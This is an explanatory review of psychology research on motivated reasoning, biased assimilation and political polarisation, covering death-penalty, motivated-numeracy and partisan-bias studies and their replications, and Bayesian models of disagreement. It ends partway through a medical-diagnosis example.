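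Before the students saw any criticism of a study, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards the study's conclusion. After reading only that a study had found deterrence, supporters moved 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points. After reading only that a study had found no deterrence, supporters moved 0.7 points against the death penalty and opponents 0.9 points. Kunda took this as a sign that people believe unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it.

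That conclusion now looks less secure. In the replication, participants on each side shifted by nearly three points after reading only the result of a welcome study, but almost not at all after reading only the result of an unwelcome one. Opponents who read that the death penalty deters murder reported moving 0.4 points further against it. The replication reproduced the ratings of quality, but not the early willingness to follow an unwelcome result.

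The original figures also help explain how people can move towards each study's finding and still end up further apart. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty starts at odds of 3 to 1 that it deters murder, and an opponent starts at 1 to 3. They first read the study finding deterrence, to which the supporter gives a likelihood ratio of 4 and the opponent a ratio of 2, so their odds rise to 12 to 1 and 2 to 3. They then read the study finding no deterrence, to which the supporter gives a ratio of 1/2 and the opponent a ratio of 1/4. Their odds fall to 6 to 1 and 1 to 6, which leaves them further apart than when they started.

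### Which results survived retesting

Biased assimilation has replicated well. The 1979 study used a small group of students at one university, but the online participants more than thirty years later showed almost the same preferences. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found substantial biased assimilation in essays on the death penalty and affirmative action.

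A recent survey experiment suggests that the bias is strongest when people see an issue in moral terms. In *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), American adults evaluated scientific knowledge and expert recommendations that agreed or disagreed with their views on policy. The more moral conviction people felt, the more highly they rated the experts who agreed with them. So part of the bias may come from going easy on welcome evidence, besides any extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence. However, moral conviction is an imperfect measure of how much people want a conclusion to be true, because people who feel strongly about an issue may also be more certain of the facts.

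Attitude polarisation has replicated much less well. Lord and colleagues had asked students how much their views had changed. Miller and colleagues also measured views before and after the reading. On the death penalty, participants again said they had become more extreme, especially if their views were extreme to begin with, but the before-and-after measurements showed no polarisation. On affirmative action, participants did not even report becoming more extreme.

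People may misjudge how much their own opinions have changed. A supporter who has just found one study convincing and the other shoddy might reasonably guess that she is now more in favour, and say so, even though she would give the same answer as last week if asked for her opinion. Miller and colleagues also found that people who reported becoming more extreme did not go on to write especially strong essays.

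Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), distinguished two changes that are easy to confuse. Some people begin with a moderate position and become extreme, which Kuhn and Lao count as genuine polarisation. Others begin neutral and reach a moderate position because they have worked out what they think. Genuine polarisation happened after people read mixed evidence, but not often. Kuhn and Lao also found signs that thinking about the subject was enough to produce the changes without any new evidence, so people might have become just as extreme by writing down their own opinions.

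Researchers can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of thinking only by giving different people different evidence. In the 1979 experiment, everyone read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock instead randomly assigned people to one of six combinations of two reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, found that it increases crime, or was inconclusive. They had measured everyone's opinions in an earlier survey. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected number of participants as 686.

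Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both changed their beliefs in line with the evidence. Reading two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, rather than two reports that it increases crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the change was nearly the same for both groups. Attitudes to the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the figure for opponents was too small to distinguish from no effect. The smaller effect on attitudes is not surprising, because a person can oppose executions on moral grounds whether or not they deter anyone.

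The most direct test of the 1979 result compares people who read one report on each side with people who read two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence polarizes people, it should have raised belief in deterrence among supporters of capital punishment and lowered it among opponents. Guess and Coppock estimate that it raised this belief by about 0.3 points in both groups.

The experiment is good evidence against large polarisation, although a small amount would be easy to miss. Among people who read mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty already rated their support near 6 on the seven-point scale and opponents near 2, so neither group had much room to become more extreme. Beliefs about deterrence had more room to shift, and they did not polarise either. The results are also averages, so a few people may have moved away from the evidence while most moved towards it.

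People can show biased assimilation and still change their minds towards what the evidence supports. A coffee drinker, for example, may call an unwelcome caffeine study poor work and yet give it enough weight to move towards its conclusion. An experiment that records only her opinion of the study will therefore make her look more stubborn than she is.

### One-sided evidence and people with more at stake

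When evidence is mixed, people can accept the half they like. Ordinary readers more often get a single message, such as that a vaccine is safe. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin tested the effect of such one-sided evidence in 2019. According to *When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025), she gave Americans invented research that either all supported or all opposed their position on an issue such as religion, gun control or the deterrent effect of the death penalty. Their beliefs moved in the direction of the research. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Anglin's 2019 study, and a 2025 paper she wrote with colleagues, as evidence that information can change even beliefs that people are motivated to hold, particularly when the scientific consensus is clear.

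Guess and Coppock found much the same for gun control in a representative sample of 2,122 people in the US. They ran the experiment within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when the subject was especially heated. Support for stricter gun laws was 69% among people who saw no evidence and 62% among those who saw an invented study linking stricter laws to more gun deaths and injuries.

Neither side of a debate seems consistently more stubborn. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, unwelcome reports about the death penalty changed supporters' attitudes more than opponents'. But *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) describes an experiment in which 187 undergraduates each read only one side of the case. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters' views did not change significantly.

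Seetahul and Greitemeyer suspect that such experiments make people look more open-minded than they are. Anglin asked about the same beliefs immediately before and after the reading, so participants could guess what she expected and answer accordingly. She also acknowledged that her topics may not have been especially threatening to them. In a similar German experiment on acupuncture, the researchers excluded anyone who had received it in the past ten years, which may have removed the people who cared most about it.

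Seetahul and Greitemeyer ran two experiments on violent video games, with 1,576 participants in total. Participants read summaries of studies that either all found that the games increase aggression or all found no effect. The researchers told participants that the study was about how they liked scientists to communicate, and measured their beliefs indirectly before and after the reading.

People who rarely or never played violent games shifted their beliefs towards the research, whichever version they read. Frequent players went on believing that the games do not increase aggression. After reading that the games are harmful, the most frequent players shifted towards believing that playing reduces aggression.

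As in Kunda's caffeine study, the people who resisted the findings had something to lose. But frequent players also have thousands of hours of experience, and may have concluded from it that gaming has not harmed them. Such a firm prior belief could explain why they did not change their minds. It less easily explains why the keenest players' views shifted away from the findings, so that shift is better evidence for a motive.

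The tone of a message may matter as well as its content. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked participants which political issue they cared about most and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. Polarisation appeared only when the arguments were contentious and abusive, even though challenging people on the issue they care about most should be close to ideal for producing it. An insult gives the reader a reason to dislike and perhaps distrust the writer, so the result may have little to do with how people weigh evidence.

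### Deciding that science cannot answer the question

People can also reject a finding by deciding that science cannot investigate the subject, without criticising the study itself. Geoffrey Munro tested this in *The Scientific Impotence Excuse* (2010). Participants read short research summaries that confirmed or contradicted their beliefs about a stereotype of gay people. Those whose beliefs were contradicted were more likely to say that scientific methods could not answer the question. They were also more doubtful that science could answer questions on several unrelated subjects.

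Doubts about whether studies can settle the original question might be reasonable. If a person has strong grounds for a belief and several studies contradict it, one possible explanation is that the subject is very hard to study. Extending the doubt to unrelated subjects is harder to justify. A reader who uses this excuse also avoids having to find a flaw in each study, and better studies may not change her mind, since she no longer thinks any study could settle the matter.

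If this happened often, a few unwelcome findings could damage trust in science generally. However, *Seeing the same evidence differently* found that although participants judged experts by whether the experts agreed with them, this had little effect on their general attitudes towards scientists and scientific knowledge, even among people with the strongest moral convictions. This result may be compatible with Munro's, because people can think well of scientists while believing that scientists cannot answer many questions. Munro also measured people's views immediately after they had read something they disliked, and the excuse may not last long after their irritation fades.

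### What random assignment controlled

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, except for what the researchers vary, which in most of these experiments was the evidence. Guess and Coppock can therefore be confident that the reports they showed participants caused the changes in belief. Sherman and Kunda can likewise be confident that heavy caffeine drinkers would have thought better of the same article if its conclusion had been more welcome.

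The researchers did not decide who drank coffee, played violent games or supported the death penalty. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty differ in what they want to be true, but also in what they have read and whom they trust. Swapping the two research methods ruled out one possible explanation for their ratings, but any of these differences could still explain them. In the 1979 experiment, the researchers did not quite assign students at random even to the different versions, since they seem to have alternated the versions between groups.

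Researchers can also randomly assign people a stake in the evidence. In 1985 Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told participants that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity. The participants then read one study concluding that the test was valid and another concluding that it was not. Compared with those told they had done badly, those told they had done well thought the supportive study was better conducted and more convincing, and they thought less of the critical one.

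Here the two groups should have begun with the same beliefs about themselves and about tests, but prior beliefs could still have produced the result. A woman who has always got on well with people has some reason to distrust a test that rates her as insensitive. The score gave participants both a motive to reject the test and information about it. The saliva strip experiment has the same problem.

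Kunda accepted that this objection applied to many of these studies, but she thought prior beliefs could not explain all of them, because the few researchers who had tried to rule such beliefs out had found similar results. For judgements of scientific evidence, though, her main example was her own caffeine study. *When Beliefs Yield* describes later results suggesting that the wish to maintain an identity accounts for part of biased assimilation.

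A cleaner test needs to give participants a reason to want a particular answer without giving them evidence about whether it is true, as the roles of partner and opponent did in the quiz experiment. This is easy to arrange for a quiz but much harder for the death penalty, because researchers cannot randomly assign students to have spent years opposing it.

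## Studies of political identity and reasoning skill

Dan Kahan and his colleagues proposed that conservatives who believe climate change is no great danger, and liberals who believe a gun ban reduces crime, are protecting their place in a group. This motive is less obvious than a heavy coffee drinker's reason to hope that caffeine is harmless. Kahan and his colleagues also claimed, surprisingly, that people who reason well are better at protecting their place in this way than people who reason badly.

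### Why a mistaken belief can cost so little

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start by considering how much a false belief harms the person who holds it. For example, a woman might sell tractors in a county where nearly everyone thinks global warming is a hoax. Her vote and her driving won't change the climate, whatever she believes. But if she tells customers that the climate scientists are right, they may stop trusting her and buy their tractors elsewhere.

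A mistake about caffeine could make the coffee drinker ill, but the tractor dealer has almost no practical reason to be accurate about the climate and a good reason to agree with her neighbours. The result may be identity-protective reasoning, which is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep beliefs that mark membership of a valued group. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

Kahan and colleagues consider this rational for the dealer, given what she stands to lose. But if everyone does the same, a country may fail to act on a danger to everyone. The researchers also think it is rare, because few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. Americans are not politically divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off harmful radiation, so the theory cannot explain every case of science rejection.

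The argument about social consequences shows that the dealer has a motive, but not that the motive changes what she believes. She could accept the science and keep quiet, or doubt it for reasons other than a wish to fit in. Kahan and colleagues themselves point out that people normally learn what scientists have discovered by consulting others who share their outlook, because they can best judge what those people know. If the friends she has good reason to trust are wrong about the climate, she will probably be wrong too, even if she only wants the truth.

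### Who counts as an expert

In earlier work, Kahan sorted people by their values rather than their party. One scale ran from hierarchical to egalitarian and another from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to be conservative, respect rank and authority and dislike interference with private choices. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to be liberal, want less inequality and more shared responsibility. Kahan used the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks that suit their values.

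In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed American adults profiles of invented scientists with impressive academic careers. Each profile came with an excerpt from the scientist's book on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly chose whether the excerpt described the risk as high or low. Participants then said whether the man was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

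When the scientist wrote that climate change was real and dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When the same scientist, with the same career, played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more willing than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, later estimated the overall effect at a correlation of 0.339. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scientist's position made no difference to how people judged him, and 1 would mean that it completely determined their judgements. Squaring the correlation shows that about 11% of the variation in judgements is associated with the position.

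This way of judging experts could mislead people about what most scientists think. Suppose the tractor dealer comes across twenty equally qualified climate scientists over several years. Sixteen say the danger is serious and four say it is not. If she accepts all four of the reassuring scientists as experts but only four of the other sixteen, she will think the experts are evenly split, and may sincerely say she is waiting for them to agree.

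Prior beliefs could also explain why people doubted a scientist who disagreed with them. A strong academic record should partly offset that doubt, but the experiment did not measure how confident people were beforehand or how much the record should have counted.

### The 2012 survey of scientific literacy

A year later Kahan and colleagues published *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, a survey of 1,540 American adults. Numeracy is the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. If people doubt climate science mainly because they do not understand it, those who know more science and are better with numbers should be more worried about climate change.

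People who scored higher on tests of scientific literacy and numeracy were, on average, very slightly less worried about climate change. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with scientific literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, so each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern. However, higher scores went with more concern among people whose values inclined them to worry about the climate, and with less concern among people whose values inclined them to dismiss the danger. The two groups were therefore most divided among their most scientifically literate and numerate members.

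A survey of this kind can count against a simple deficit model, because general ignorance of science cannot easily explain why the best-informed hierarchical individualists were the most doubtful. But it can't show that their knowledge made them doubtful, since people who follow politics closely may learn both more science and more of their own side's arguments. An engineer who reads a conservative newspaper every day, for instance, might score well on the tests and know a dozen objections to climate models without having used his mathematical skill to defend anything. To find out whether skill itself increases bias, the researchers needed to observe people using it.

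### The skin-cream problem

Kahan and colleagues did this with a small table of numbers. In the spring of 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy and then a problem about an invented experiment. Some participants read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes and had counted how many patients got better or worse, with and without it:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
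|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not.

A hasty reader sees that 223 patients improved with the cream and only 75 got worse, and concludes that it works. But rashes often clear up without treatment, so those two figures mean little by themselves. Another hasty reader compares the 223 who improved with the cream to the 107 who improved without it. That is also a mistake, because many more people used the cream. As McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains, the right method is to compare the rates of improvement:

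- with the cream, 223 of 298 patients improved, or about 75%;
- without the cream, 107 of 128 patients improved, or about 84%.

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who did not. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a different story, about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

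| | Crime decreased | Crime increased |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Did not ban concealed handguns | 107 | 21 |

The correct answer here is that crime was less likely to fall in cities with a ban, which would please most conservatives. A hasty reader would conclude that the ban reduced crime, which would please most liberals. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants in each story, which reversed both answers.

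Kahan and colleagues predicted that the most numerate liberals and conservatives would disagree the most. If poor reasoning is what divides people over facts, these two groups should instead have come closest to agreeing. The researchers expected a numerate conservative looking at the table above to dislike the quick answer because it favours gun control, and so to work out the percentages, while an equally numerate liberal would like the quick answer and stop there. A conservative who is poor with numbers may dislike the quick answer just as much but fail to find the flaw in it.

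### What the most numerate people did

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate 10%, 75% solved the skin-cream version, but only 57% solved the gun version.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people whose side the gun data supported with people whose side the data contradicted. Among those who got three questions right on the numeracy test, people on the favoured side were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly. Among those who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. When the table was about skin cream, liberals and conservatives did about equally well at every level of numeracy.

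Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to interpret the data correctly when it showed crime rising after a ban, but only 3 points more likely when it showed crime falling. Among liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the correct answer suited their politics and 11 points when it did not. Neither the 3-point nor the 11-point advantage was statistically distinguishable from zero.

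These results made the study famous, but they were not very precise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The most numerate tenth of the sample was only about 110 people. If they were spread evenly over the four versions of the problem and two political sides, there were about 14 people in each combination, although the model also used everyone else's answers.

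Another result fit the theory poorly. Regardless of politics, participants were about 26 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the data showed that a ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected gun bans not to work. If prior beliefs like these can shift answers by 26 points across the whole sample, they might also explain much of the difference between liberals and conservatives, who start with different beliefs about guns.

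The process Kahan described does not obviously require a wish to believe something, either. A reader might stop at the quick answer because it pleases her, or because it matches what she already thinks and so seems likely to be right. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, examines how the effect could arise under Kahan's own understanding of motivated reasoning, and calls the evidence for it "hardly settled at present".

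### The replications

Kahan and colleagues had circulated the paper since September 2013, so other researchers began testing the result before the journal published it. In one early attempt, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people in general read the table in ways that suited their politics, but the most numerate did not do so more than others. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to be a convincing test. Kahan and Peters made a related complaint about failed replications, arguing that small groups of volunteers do not represent ordinary Americans.

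*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger test, with a plan of analysis registered in advance. Participants favoured answers that suited their ideology, but often to the same degree whatever their numeracy. Where numeracy did make a difference, only the most numerate participants showed this bias, whereas Kahan and colleagues had found a 25-point gap even among people with low numeracy scores. Persson and colleagues concluded that the evidence for motivated numeracy was weaker than people had thought.

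The hardest test to dismiss is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans, twice as many as Kahan, from a randomly selected national panel. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the numbers from Kahan's study in a story about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

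People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of politics even appeared larger among less numerate people. A politically welcome answer raised accuracy by about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy, compared with about 2 points among those with above-average numeracy, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

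Stagnaro and colleagues also counted the earlier attempts by other teams. One team, in Australia, had reproduced the numeracy effect. Six had failed to, and three had mixed results, including Persson and colleagues. Other studies differ in their details but give it little further support:

- Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, used tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and treatments with 1,114 participants. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well, so there was no political bias for numeracy to increase.
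- Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed people in Britain two invented studies, one finding that stricter rules cut carbon dioxide emissions and one finding that they raised them. People's attitudes to such rules biased their reading of the data, but numeracy did not change the size of that bias. Numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results.
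- Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and found no numeracy effect when they grouped people by political identity. They did find one when they grouped people by what they had believed about gun control beforehand.

### Prior beliefs among skilled reasoners

Yu and Opfer's result suggests that Kahan may have found a real effect but misidentified it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, had already examined this possibility in three studies. Because political identity and factual beliefs usually go together, they first asked people what they believed about the issue and controlled for those beliefs statistically. Identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but no more among sophisticated thinkers than among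 others. Sophistication did fairly consistently increase the effect of prior beliefs.

That could explain the 2012 survey's results even if respondents had no wish to protect an identity. Careful reasoners may have thought harder about how their beliefs fit together, and so may notice sooner when a new claim conflicts with them. If liberals and conservatives start with different information, careful reasoning could then move them further apart. But Stagnaro and colleagues checked for the same pattern in their larger sample and found that numerate people relied on their prior beliefs no more than anyone else did, which casts doubt on this explanation.

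Tappin and his colleagues also compared people's changes of belief with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that the results were inconsistent with the idea that sophistication magnifies political bias.

The claim that reasoning skill makes political bias worse now has little experimental support. The original experiment was too small to settle the question, and the larger, more representative one did not show the effect. But skill did not remove the bias either, since the most numerate people in the 2023 study were still more accurate when the answer suited them, by about as much as everyone else. The link in the 2012 survey between skill and wider division over climate change may well be real, but its cause is unknown.

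The effect of political identity has held up better than the effect of skill and is stronger evidence for motivated reasoning. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. The remaining 8.1 points would be hard to explain without some influence of identity if the study had measured prior beliefs perfectly, but a brief question about a policy's effects probably misses some of what people believe. Two people who both say that gun control "probably" reduces crime may differ in how sure they are and in how many studies they remember, and those differences may correlate with political identity.

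Some of the bias may also come from people giving up on the arithmetic and guessing. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for Islamic extremism in German towns. Participants tended to interpret it in line with their ideology. A text explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer likewise found that people were far more accurate with data shown as shaded lines than with the same data in a table.

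These results could mean that people who don't care much about the answer fall back on their beliefs when the calculation looks tedious. They also fit Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion they want when they can no longer justify it, because 75% printed beside 84% is hard to overlook. Under either explanation, presenting the figures more clearly would help more than teaching people to calculate.

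### Whether one side is more biased

Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each party's supporters thought the other side was much more biased than their own.

To compare the two sides, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with a total of 18,815 American participants, on partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's political side. In each experiment, participants judged information that was as similar as possible except in its political implications. In some experiments, they read the same scientific study with different results, as in the death-penalty experiment. In others, they read the same welfare policy, with the support of either Democrats or Republicans in Congress. The analysis included only experiments in which participants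 judged the information itself, for instance by rating the quality of a study, and excluded those that measured only people's general opinions afterwards.

| Group | Number of experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 51 | 0.245 |
| Liberals | 51 | 0.235 |
| Conservatives | 51 | 0.255 |
| Experiments using scientific information | 16 | 0.268 |
| Experiments using other information | 35 | 0.235 |
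| Published experiments | 42 | 0.266 |
| Unpublished experiments | 9 | 0.139 |

A correlation of 0.245 is modest. Suppose one person rates a study whose result she likes, and another rates the same study with a result he dislikes. Without bias, she would give the higher rating about 50 times in 100. With a bias of this size, she would do so roughly 64 times in 100. That difference is large enough to matter when millions of people judge the same research, but the quality of the evidence could still have a large effect on their ratings.

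The results behind the average also varied widely. Some experiments showed almost no bias, while the one about welfare policies showed a correlation of nearly 0.7. Bias was about half as large in the unpublished experiments as in the published ones, which suggests that the average could be somewhat too high. However, a standard statistical test showed no sign that researchers were withholding weak results.

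The difference between liberals and conservatives was too small to distinguish from zero. This surprised psychologists who had linked conservatism to rigid thinking and a dislike of threatening information. Ditto and colleagues pointed out that both findings could be true, because people may differ in general habits of mind without differing in how they judge a particular study.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost rejected this conclusion in *False Equivalence* (2019), arguing that researchers had picked a small, unrepresentative set of topics, partly to avoid finding differences between liberals and conservatives. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that most of the experiments were not meant to compare the two groups, so the researchers had little reason to avoid finding differences. The topics also included many of the main disputes in American politics,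 such as abortion, gun control, health care and global warming. Ditto and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of all political questions.

Their reply is reasonable for the question they asked, which was whether the two sides are equally biased when each has an equal chance to be. But equally biased sides can still reject different amounts of science. Suppose a liberal and a conservative are equally biased, each rejecting half of the well-supported findings they dislike. If the conservative dislikes eight such findings and the liberal dislikes two, the conservative will reject four and the liberal one. How many unwelcome findings each side faces depends on what scientists have discovered and which discoveries have become political.

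Baron and Jost's second objection was that the experiments do not show bias, because prior beliefs could explain the results. Ditto and colleagues answered that prior beliefs should affect a person's final opinion but not her verdict on the quality of a study. Kahan's formal definition of politically motivated reasoning relies on the same distinction. Someone who judged every study only by whether it agreed with her could never learn that she was wrong. Ditto and colleagues compared the experiments to those in which people give an essay a lower mark because they think a woman wrote it, which most people would call bias.

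The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an essay writer's sex is not evidence of the essay's quality, whereas a surprising result can be evidence that something went wrong in a study. The 51 experiments therefore show that people's judgements have a partisan bias, but not how much of that bias comes from what people want to be true. Celniker and Ditto later tried to find that out by measuring preferences and prior beliefs separately.

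Baron and Jost also complained that social psychologists are too eager to present the two sides as equivalent. Ditto and colleagues worried more about a bias in favour of liberals, because most of the profession is liberal, though they accepted that other biases could also do harm. Readers of this research are partisans too, and neither accusation is much evidence of whether the results are correct.

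### Findings that liberals and academics dislike

Washburn and Skitka (2018), in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, gave liberals and conservatives tables much like Kahan's. Participants read about a study on one of several issues, such as carbon emissions, and tried to work out what it had found. The researchers then told them the correct interpretation. Both groups misread the numbers more often when the correct answer went against their attitudes. They also agreed less with the correct interpretation, and trusted the researchers who gave it less, when they disliked it.

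Prior beliefs explain this second step less easily than they explain most ratings of research quality. A person who is sure that a policy works has some reason to doubt a study finding that it failed, but much less reason to doubt that 75% is smaller than 84%. Some participants may still have treated a question about how to interpret the numbers as a question about whether the policy worked.

Liberals may be particularly sensitive to research on differences between social groups. Winegard, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Equalitarianism*, asked people to judge the credibility of invented studies. In some versions men or White people scored higher on a desirable trait, and in others women or Black people did. Liberals found the same study less credible when men or White people scored higher.

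Winegard and colleagues also showed some participants both versions, one after the other, to address the objection that liberals simply had prior beliefs about which result was more likely. Participants' ratings of each version depended on which they had seen first, as though they were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answer. They could have openly judged the two versions differently if they had thought there was a good reason to, so the result suggests that they would have regarded the difference in ratings as unfair if they had noticed it. But it can't show that a wish produced that difference.

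People who produce and review research can have strong preferences too. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 professors about conclusions that many in their field consider taboo, such as the claim that biology helps explain why fewer women than men work in science and engineering. The professors disagreed widely about whether these conclusions were true, and those more confident that a conclusion was true said they were more reluctant to express it. Many feared that colleagues would shun or attack them.

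The professors are in much the same position as the tractor dealer, except that some of them report accepting the unpopular conclusion and keeping quiet about it because of pressure from the group. Their silence could affect other people's beliefs, because a young researcher who never hears a colleague defend a conclusion may reasonably take that as evidence that it is false.

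## Formal models of unbiased people who reject sound evidence

When Baron and Jost objected that prior beliefs could explain the experiments on partisan bias, they were using an argument that applies to most research on motivated reasoning. It goes like this:

1. People's wishes and prior beliefs usually agree. A man who has campaigned against a vaccine for years wants it to be dangerous, and he also thinks it is.
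2. A person who only wants the truth should be more doubtful of a study if it contradicts a well-supported belief.
3. So if the campaigner judges a reassuring study harshly, the cause could be his wish, his belief or both. His harsh judgement alone doesn't reveal which.

Even researchers looking for motivated reasoning accept much of this. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) concede that it may be perfectly rational to discard information far from what one already believes. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) argues that political partisans do engage in motivated reasoning, but grants that most of the usual evidence for it is weak.

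### Three parents and one announcement

Suppose a national academy of science announces that a new vaccine is safe. Three parents read the announcement. Each wants only to know the truth, and each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the vaccine is safe. They differ in what they think of the academy:

| | Chance of the announcement if the vaccine is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety afterwards |
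|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Second parent | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Third parent | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 25% |

The first parent thinks the academy checks vaccines carefully. The second thinks it approves whatever the manufacturers send, so she learns nothing from the announcement. The third thinks it covers up for the manufacturers. He expects it to quickly issue a reassuring statement if a vaccine is dangerous, but rarely to issue one if the vaccine is safe.

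All three applied Bayes' rule correctly, and none has a directional goal. The second parent may even want to hear that the vaccine is safe, because her son is due to get it next week, but she still has no reason to change her mind. If the academy is careful and honest, she has failed to accept a well-supported finding even though she did not engage in motivated reasoning.

To move away from the academy's conclusion, the third parent needs a stranger belief than the second. He must think the academy is more likely to make its announcement if the vaccine is dangerous than if it is safe. Thinking the academy is biased would only be a reason to ignore it. People do sometimes have grounds for this stranger belief. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins describe an "observer effect", in which someone overhears a well-informed speaker advising people whose interests conflict with her own.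 She may sensibly do the opposite of what he recommends.

A fourth parent also starts at 50%. He has already refused the vaccine for his daughter and would hate to have been wrong. He would normally trust the academy as much as the first parent does, but this time he recalls scandals he has read about until he is sure the academy would have made the announcement whether or not it was true. He therefore gives the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 50%.

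A researcher who records the beliefs of the second and fourth parents before and after the announcement will get identical results, so the two are observationally equivalent. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that even someone who knows a person's prior and posterior beliefs can't tell whether she followed Bayes' rule without also knowing the true likelihood ratio. Asking the parents what they think of the academy wouldn't help much either, since the fourth parent would sincerely give the same answers as the second.

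### Why a fair reader may rate a study harshly

A short calculation shows why a person's prior beliefs should sometimes affect her verdict on the quality of a study. Ditto and colleagues had argued, in reply to Baron and Jost, that prior beliefs should affect her final opinion but not this verdict.

Suppose one reader is 90% sure that a pesticide harms bees and another thinks the chance is 10%. Both then read a report from a laboratory they have never heard of, which found that the pesticide does harm bees. Both think there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is competent, in which case its results are right 90% of the time. Otherwise its results are no better than a coin toss.

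If the pesticide is harmful, the chance of this report is half of 90% plus half of 50%, or 70%. If it is harmless, the chance is half of 10% plus half of 50%, or 30%. Both readers should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. The believer's estimate of the probability of harm rises from 90% to about 95%, and the sceptic's from 10% to about 21%.

Their opinions of the laboratory, however, move in opposite directions. The believer got the result he would expect from competent researchers, so he now thinks there is a 62% chance that they are competent. The sceptic got the result she would expect from incompetent ones, so she lowers her estimate to 26%. If a psychologist asked them to rate the study, their answers would look like biased assimilation, although both gave the report exactly the weight it deserved.

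The disagreement also carries over to other subjects. If the laboratory next reports on a food additive, the believer should give its result a ratio of about 3 and the sceptic about 1.5. After a few such episodes, two people who began with the same opinion of an institution could end up like the first and second parents.

### How unbiased people can move apart

In 2014 Jern, Chang and Kemp devised a medical puzzle in which unbiased people should polarise. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated it with 314 American adults in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. A patient has one of four invented diseases, AL1, AL2, HY1 or HY2, and the doctor mainly wants to know whether it is an AL disease or an HY disease. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 10% of the time. The doctor runs it twice and gets AL1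 once and HY1 once.

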